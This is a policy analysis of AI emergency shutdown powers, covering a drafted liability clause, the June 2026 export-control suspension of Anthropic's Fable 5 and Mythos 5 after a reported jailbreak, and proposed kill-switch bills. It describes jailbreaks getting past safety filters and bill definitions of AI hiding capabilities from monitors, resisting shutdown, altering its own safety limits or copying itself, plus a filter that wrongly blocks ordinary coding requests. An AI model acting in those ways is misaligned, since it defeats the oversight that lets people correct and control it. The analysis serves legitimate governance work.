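1. During a declared AI emergency, a company does not owe damages for a loss that its emergency safeguard causes. This includes losses from being unable to use an AI system, and it applies to contract claims as well as negligence.
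2. An emergency safeguard is a change that restricts an existing model or access to it. The protection lasts 30 days unless an official renews it.
3. The company must already hold a certificate from an independent auditor that it tested the model and has a working rollback plan. It must report the hazard to the government within 24 hours of discovering it.
4. The company remains liable for any loss that would have happened without the safeguard, and for carelessness in designing, testing or releasing the model.
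5. A company that obeys a written government order to withdraw a model has the same protection, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It does not need a certificate.
6. The company must refund fees for service it does not provide, and must pay into a fund for people whom the safeguard physically injures.
7. A company loses this protection if it acts recklessly or lies to the auditor, the government or its customers about the hazard or the safeguard.

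The first part mentions contracts to avoid a dispute like the one over AstraZeneca's consent form. The fifth part follows section 707, and leaves out the certificate because a company without one should still obey.

Suppose a fictional developer, Tolliver, holds a valid certificate. On a Monday, it learns that a jailbreak lets attackers use its model to sabotage water plants. It reports the flaw that afternoon, and officials declare an AI emergency. That evening, Tolliver installs a filter that blocks every request about industrial control software.

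An engineering firm in Ohio uses the model to maintain bottling machines. The filter locks the firm out for six days, so it misses a deadline and has to pay its client a $300,000 penalty. It sues Tolliver for breach of contract. The clause bars this claim because the firm would have met its deadline without the filter. The firm gets back $900, six days of its $4,500 monthly fee.

On Wednesday, attackers get past the filter with a new version of the jailbreak and wreck a water company's pumps, which cost $8 million to repair. The water company sues, alleging that Tolliver's testers had warned about this kind of misuse and that managers released the model anyway. Tolliver replies that the loss came from the failure of a protected safeguard. That defense might work under wording like the PREP Act's, but it fails under this clause because the attackers would have wrecked the pumps even if there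 had been no filter. The water company can continue with its case, though it still has to prove that Tolliver was careless and that the model made the attack possible. If Tolliver hid the testers' warning from the auditor, the engineering firm can sue as well.

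## The forced suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

No US law gives officials a general power to withdraw an AI model. When the Commerce Department wanted to block foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used export law, and Anthropic ended up switching both models off for everyone.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for companies that defend important software. The public got Fable 5, whose filters pass requests on topics such as hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the US government before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters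 that the government had approved its release.

### From the launch to the shutdown

On Thursday, June 11, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else and then repeated it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

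The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a Politico report that senior officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

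The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export either model or transfer it to any "foreign person", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models worldwide.

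The table follows the next 19 days, based mainly on the reporting above and on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 14 | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask officials to lift the restrictions |
| June 16 | Talks in Washington reach an impasse; Bloomberg publishes Lutnick's letter |
| June 18 | Four members of the House send Lutnick 12 questions |
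| June 23 | Legion, an Anthropic customer, sues the US government |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organizations |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export license system for goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

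US law can treat sharing technology within the country as an export. If an American chip company shows a controlled design to a visiting French engineer in California, for example, the law treats this as an export to France. This "deemed export" rule exists because the engineer could carry the knowledge home. It covers a company's own staff on temporary visas, but not US citizens or permanent residents.

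BIS normally announces new controls in public rules. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately and privately imposes a license requirement on that company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

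Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

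Lawyers doubted that either ground covered remote use of the models. Users send Fable 5 questions and get answers, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

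The department's best reply is probably that a rival could use access for distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce some of the model's abilities, giving access starts to look like giving away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to the source code.

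Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. He called the legal framework at least "facially plausible", but he wrote the day before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The second ground looks especially weak because it concerns particular countries, while the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

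### Why Americans lost access too

The directive's terms allowed any American to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic later added that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

An ordinary account might hold an email address and a card number, neither of which shows whether the user is a citizen. Citizenship is even harder to check for business customers. If an insurance company in Ohio has built Fable 5 into a program that its 3,000 employees share, Anthropic sees requests from one American company and can't tell which come from a Brazilian analyst on a temporary visa. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, most developers would probably have switched everything off.

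Anthropic might have restored access for American users gradually by checking passports, but that would have taken time and meant collecting sensitive documents from a very large number of people. An order that excludes people by nationality is therefore nearly a complete withdrawal for any widely used model, at least in the first days. Officials could have avoided this by naming organizations that could keep their access, as Lutnick did two weeks later for Mythos 5.

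### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could bypass the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He called this the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said the administration had issued the export order reluctantly. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

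Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could be found by other public models. After two more weeks of tests, it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

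Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion also had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. The government has not published its own technical assessment. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this particular jailbreak.

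Even so, the order may not have been a mistake. A small gap in a safeguard can be the first sign of a larger one, and an official with a day to decide could not have run two weeks of tests. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

Apart from the jailbreak, officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos. The Semafor article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the order to suspicions that an organization connected with China had used the model. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had already approved. One of the additions was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut it off when the government asked, according to a source close to the company. The firm named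 in news reports has denied such ties. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

This second worry would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Trusted organizations had deliberately been given that model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. But Lutnick's letter gave only a general reason, a risk that the models could reach foreign military intelligence, so Anthropic could not tell which problem it had to solve.

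The lack of a published reason for the export order also made it easier to suspect retaliation. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge struck down that label in August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The ruling concerned a different department and a different order, so it doesn't prove that the export order was retaliation. A published reason would have let outsiders judge whether it was.

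### What customers and defenders lost

Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Switching was harder for businesses whose software called Fable 5 automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools, customer systems and AI agents for hidden connections to either model, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version.

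Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, makes software for litigators. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the model was integral to building and running its product. It sued the government rather than Anthropic and asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to cancel.

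The government aimed to prevent cyberattacks, but the suspension also deprived security teams of a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies around the world as weakened by the loss. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

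The suspension probably did less damage than it could have, because the models had been out for only three days and few people could have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much more dangerous.

### The terms of return

Mythos 5 came back first although it has fewer safeguards, which makes sense because Anthropic knew who was using it. Lutnick's letter of June 26 dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on the list. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

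It is not entirely clear what Anthropic had to do in return. Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" on the risks and committed to work with the government on standards and future releases, but he gave no details. On June 30, he announced that BIS had evaluated the risks the models "now presented" and that the controls were withdrawn, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

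Anthropic says it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that the filter also wrongly blocks ordinary requests to write or debug code more often. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, users got very little extra safety in return for these wrongly blocked requests.

The company also made four promises:

- to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them
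- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide researchers and computing power for joint work on AI security
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that anyone could find might still score low overall if it only lets users do what free software already does. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first factor. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind on June 12, so each side could call the same report trivial or grave.

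### Demands for a legal justification

On June 18, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. In the letter, released by Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked for the factual basis of the order and the technical tests behind it. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, when officials had first warned Anthropic, and who could decide to restore access. Other questions were whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before identifying an emerging technology, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. They requested answers by June 26.

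At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. License applications normally involve the State, Defense and Energy departments, but he said "is informed" letters don't require their approval. He would not confirm that Jassy's warning had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

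When members asked who had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing center. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, or it may have been more worried about the model's abilities than about its filters. No assessment has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right.

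Kessler also told members that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary review process in Executive Order 14409. The suspension order can therefore also serve as a threat, which makes it more important to know when officials may issue such an order.

### A comparison with the FDA's powers

The closest medical equivalent to the suspension is the FDA revoking an emergency use authorization. The table compares the two on five points. The comparison is an inference from the two sets of rules. One important difference is that Anthropic did not need permission to release its models.

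| | FDA revocation | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The statute lists the grounds | Broad grounds in export law; none written for AI models |
| Stated reasons | The FDA must publish them promptly | A general risk, named in a private letter without evidence |
| Graded conditions | The FDA can narrow a product's use instead of ending it | None at first; a list of approved users after 14 days |
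| Review | The FDA must review authorizations periodically; courts have little say | No interagency review; officials reassessed the models during the talks |
| Route back | The company can submit new data or seek full approval | A license application on paper; private negotiation in practice |

The FDA can also revoke an authorization without notice, so the lack of warning does not set the order apart. Anthropic's access to the courts was not much weaker than a drug company's would be. The Export Control Reform Act rules out most ordinary court review of the department's decisions, so a challenger has to argue, as Legion did, that officials exceeded their powers.

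The biggest gap was in whether outsiders could check the government's reasons. Doctors could check the FDA's reasons for revoking the hydroxychloroquine authorization against published research. Lutnick's letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it, and it contained no evidence that a security researcher could examine.

Restoring access was also difficult. A license application suits a company shipping a machine to one buyer in Germany, but Anthropic would have needed permission covering millions of users it could not identify. Realistically, it had to persuade Lutnick, who had not put in writing what he would require.

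### Five hours to stop, 18 days to undo

Officials issued the order about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic shut the models down in less than five hours. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. That is a good objection for a model whose weights anyone can download, but both of these models ran on servers where Anthropic could cut off access. If the danger had been as serious as Sacks described, this speed would have been valuable, and requiring a full review first could have been disastrous.

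Lifting the order took 18 days, and Fable 5 users waited one more day for access. Some of this time went into useful work, such as training and testing the new filter, but much of it seems to have gone into deciding what Anthropic had to achieve. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at first insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. By June 18, Politico was reporting that the two sides were instead discussing how to judge the severity of future jailbreaks, which gave Anthropic a goal it could meet.

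The order also made the repair harder, because for all 18 days Anthropic needed a license for its own foreign engineers to use Fable 5. The June 26 exemption for its foreign staff covered only Mythos 5.

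## Proposed laws that would let governments shut down AI models

Six weeks after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let officials stop an AI model without relying on export law. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. In November 2026, California officials recommended a shutdown power for their state, and three House members outlined another federal bill. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

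The Kill Switch Act is the simplest of the proposed laws, but its wording would probably have ruled out an order in June. The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before anyone is hurt and has much better rules for ending an order. However, a company might have to obey an order for 45 days before a court could consider most of its objections.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on July 23, 2026. Lieu's website has a print of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) dated ten days earlier. The print has the same official title as the House record of the introduced bill, and its main thresholds, deadlines and penalties match those in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), a November Broadband Breakfast report on H.R.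 9917.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers only companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so officials could change the thresholds.

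DHS would also have to write a rule requiring each company to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from answering requests
- cut off its users
- suspend an account or a pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky
- shut the whole system down

When writing this rule, DHS must consider requiring milder options too, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. It must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

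The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
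- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

Nothing that happens during structured testing counts.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident and can require any of the four actions that companies must be able to take. The company must keep the model's weights and operating records, warn affected users as far as is practical, and confirm that it has complied. DHS then verifies compliance, and the secretary reports to Congress.

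After the secretary issues an order, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but it must obey in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. It apparently doesn't have to wait for the secretary's answer first, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Defying an order for 18 days, the length of the June export order, could cost $360 million. That would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, but a company that took in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could afford to keep going. Against a company that large, the secretary's power to ask the attorney general to seek a court order is probably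 more useful. Other violations, such as failing to report an incident, carry a maximum penalty of $2 million a day.

### Gaps in the bill

The words "has occurred" cause the biggest problem. Take Tolliver, the fictional developer whose model had a jailbreak that attackers could use to sabotage water plants. When Tolliver discovers the jailbreak on Monday, nobody has used it yet, so DHS can't order anything. On Wednesday, attackers do $8 million of damage to a water company's pumps, far below the $100 million threshold. DHS could try to call this a loss-of-control scenario because Tolliver never meant its model to help saboteurs, but the bill's examples describe a system acting against its developer, not people misusing it.

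The same definition is very broad in other respects. An AI agent that disobeys an instruction in any "high-stakes context" might qualify even if it harms nobody. The proportionality requirement should stop the secretary from shutting down a model over a trivial fault, but the bill would still give DHS more power over a scheduling agent that disobeys an instruction than over a jailbreak that could help someone poison a city.

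Several other gaps would matter in practice:

- **Late reports.** A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. An emergency power is of little use if officials learn about the emergency two weeks late.
- **Tests that go wrong.** The exclusion for structured testing may leave out incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an OpenAI evaluation with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out.
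- **New models.** The $500 million must come from "such technology" in the previous year. If this means the particular model, every new model is exempt until at least the following January. If it means all of a company's large models, the gap affects only companies new to the market.
- **No end date.** An order has no time limit, and the bill has no criteria for lifting one. A company that repairs the flaw in the third week has no right to ask the secretary for another look.
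- **No money.** Customers get no compensation for their losses, and a company that obeys gets no protection if they sue.

The June 2026 case would probably not have qualified. The jailbreak came from researchers' tests, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. The models were three days old, so they had no revenue from 2025. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos doesn't resemble any of the four incidents either. The bill's sponsors nonetheless pointed to the events of June 12 when they announced it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

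Congress could fix most of these problems with small changes. The bill could allow an order when an incident "has occurred or is imminent", count revenue from all of a company's large models, and make every order expire unless the secretary renews it. It would also need to list serious misuse by people as a covered incident.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the much longer *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Most of it concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

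The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute to the harm by helping someone make or release a weapon (including a cyber weapon), committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

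Officials could use this power before anyone is hurt. They could act against Tolliver's model on Monday if they had good reason to think the jailbreak would soon help someone attack a large water system. The power also has no revenue threshold and covers models that a developer uses only internally, so it avoids two more of the Kill Switch Act's gaps.

The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The secretary would first have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order would require a full written finding.

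| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Developer's request for a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the order |
| Hearing and decision | Within 30 days of the request |
| Final order | 90 days, renewable if the secretary makes a new finding |
| Answer to a developer's request to lift an order | Within 14 days |

Every order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the criteria for lifting them. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also explain how. The secretary must lift an order once those criteria are met or the imminent risk has passed. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate for most of these things.

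An order can also be limited to particular users or purposes, or depend on particular safeguards. Commerce could have let approved security teams keep using Mythos 5 from the first day, or blocked Fable 5 only until Anthropic had installed a better filter.

The provisional order is the weak point. No court can review one before a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The June suspension lasted less than half of that 45-day provisional period. At the hearing, the department must share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the hearing officer works for the same secretary who issued it. The secretary must publish final orders but only has to send provisional ones to Congress, within three days. A better law would include a right to ask a judge for a decision within a week, while the order stays in force.

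The Fable 5 jailbreak was probably not a catastrophic risk under this definition, because a few minor software flaws fall far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic could also have argued that other public models gave the same help, since the definition covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". But the department could have replied that the bill's separate exclusion for public information does not cover information that comes only from other AI models. A preliminary determination might have lasted a few weeks on that basis, but a final order would have been hard to defend on the public evidence.

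Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would formally rule out using export controls for that purpose, but an official could still impose them by citing a different reason, such as access by foreign military intelligence, which is one of the grounds Commerce used in June.

The FRONTIER Act sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million per day for each violation of an order, so a single violation lasting 18 days would cost at most $180 million. That is half the figure under the Kill Switch Act, but the FRONTIER Act also allows up to 10 years in prison for willful violations, which executives would probably take more seriously than a fine.

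### PREP Act immunity for AI auditors

The FRONTIER Act also borrows directly from the PREP Act. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that continually assesses their safety work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says that an organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours so that the department can consider an emergency order.

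These organizations would be immune from "all claims for loss" arising from a catastrophe that involves a model they assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The bill uses the PREP Act's definition of willful misconduct and its standard of proof. An organization that followed its legal duties and the department's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

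The case for this immunity is fairly strong. An auditor might earn a few million dollars for assessing a model whose failure could cost billions, and few insurers would cover that risk. The auditor also didn't create the hazard, and the developer that did gets no immunity. But people hurt by a model that an auditor carelessly approved could sue only the developer, which might be bankrupt by then. The threat of losing its license gives an auditor some reason to be careful. Still, the immunity provision sets up no program to compensate injured people, whereas the PREP Act has the CICP, though it compensates them poorly.

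Section 8 gives no immunity to developers and cloud companies that obey an emergency order. This omission is strange because they would have to break contracts to comply.

### California's report and the SAFE AI Act outline

California's Government Operations Agency prepared "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The Governor of California announced the report on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends emergency shutdowns, mandatory safety standards, ongoing outside testing, and a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

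UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would let state officials issue an emergency order only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it while the case continued. Officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong.

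The power is a backstop that would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also proposes cutting the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Both ideas are sensible because a developer usually knows its own system best and can act sooner than an official, but someone needs to be able to step in if it does nothing.

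The recommendations go further than California's existing law. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, described its provision on shutdown ability as only a disclosure requirement. The analysis contrasted this with SB 1047, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models.

A day after California's announcement, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties and due process. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones. The sponsors have not published the bill's text, so it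 is not yet clear how easily officials could use the power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name, on testing by a federal standards agency.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats emergency power much as California does. It would rely mainly on binding safety standards but let the government intervene when an imminent threat "outruns the standards in force", subject to prompt court review.

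The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Latest status |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | An outline, with bill text still to come |
| California's report | Recommendations without legal force; legislators can introduce bills from December 7 |

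The FRONTIER Act's future depends partly on a dispute about state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's new version would displace only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. California's shutdown power might survive even the original version, since emergency orders are not among the subjects it bars states from regulating, but the state would lose many of the audits and reports that would warn its officials of a danger.

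Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will be part of the House leadership. President Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

### What a rollback needs

A legal power to restrict a model is useful only to the extent that the company can restrict it safely. Switching a model off on the company's own servers is fairly easy, as Anthropic showed in June. Returning millions of users to an earlier version is harder, and the company has to prepare for it in advance.

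The company must first keep a complete earlier version of the model, including its weights, filters, settings and the software that runs it. It also needs enough computers to run that version. If the current model normally handles 10 million requests an hour and the company has only enough machines for the earlier one to handle 4 million, someone has to decide beforehand which customers come first. Hospitals should probably rank above casual users.

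The earlier version must also lack the flaw, and a jailbreak often works on several generations of a model. For example, a rollback would not have removed the weakness reported in June, because every other model Anthropic tested had it too. Engineers need to test the old model against the new attack before switching to it.

Services that depend on the model also need to prepare for a rollback. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to sort 20,000 patient messages a day by urgency. The earlier version sorts the messages well but puts its answer in the wrong format 3% of the time, so the group's software can't read 600 answers a day. If one of those messages describes a heart attack, the rollback could kill the patient. The group could prevent this by testing the older model on a sample of messages every month and by sending a nurse any answer its software can't read.

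AI agents are also difficult to shut down because they may be halfway through a task. An agent that has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another shouldn't simply be switched off. The company needs a record of what each agent was doing and a way to cancel its passwords and permissions, so that a copy running elsewhere can't keep using them.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes the plan in California's report for containment procedures that developers would work out with their cloud providers. The procedures would cover stopping a training run, disabling agents and limiting access. Independent technical bodies would test them regularly, partly to make sure that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to carry out a shutdown, but its text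 does not explicitly require regular drills.

A rollback cannot retrieve weights that someone has stolen or that the developer has published. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified copies of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It would also bind people who know about the order and act together with the developer, which might include a cloud company that hosts the model. But it would not reach someone in another country who has already downloaded the weights and has no connection to the developer.

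Officials could still ask websites to remove the model's files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. They could also warn likely targets to repair their systems. These steps would slow the model's spread and give defenders more time, but they would not end the danger. An order is much more useful before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could block a planned release of weights if the release itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

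### Objections to a shutdown power

One objection is that officials would misuse the power. They could threaten a company that had criticized the government, or shut down a popular model to help a rival. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department gives this worry some basis in fact. Supporters can reply that officials already have such power in a worse form, as the June order showed, and that a clear statute could limit them.

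The proposals differ in the checks they place on shutdown orders. The Kill Switch Act does not require the secretary to publish an order or give the company written reasons, and it sets no deadline for the report to Congress. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons, and California's plan would let a judge suspend an order immediately. Even a well-written law can't entirely prevent informal pressure, because a company may give in to a phone call if it knows an order could follow.

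A shutdown could also seriously harm hospitals, banks and security teams that rely on the model. Officials should compare the harm they expect to prevent with the harm they will cause. If they think there is a 5% chance that leaving a model on until its developer finishes a repair will lead to a $10 billion attack, the expected loss is $500 million. A complete shutdown that costs customers $60 million a day would then cost more than it saves if the repair takes longer than about eight days. Disabling one feature would be a far better choice if it removed most of the risk for $5 million a day.

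Real officials won't have such precise numbers, and the calculation changes if many people could die. But the example shows why a law should require the mildest measure that works, as California's report does. The Kill Switch Act calls only for "proportionate" action. It requires DHS to consider critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but not when issuing an order.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments may be unable to shut down the most dangerous models, because they could be running on foreign servers or exist as published or stolen copies. A shutdown law could even reward developers for releasing their weights. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn a lot from it, so a developer that gave its weights away might escape the law entirely, although its model would be the hardest to stop. DHS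 could close part of this gap when it updates the definitions, since it must consider how companies make their weights available.

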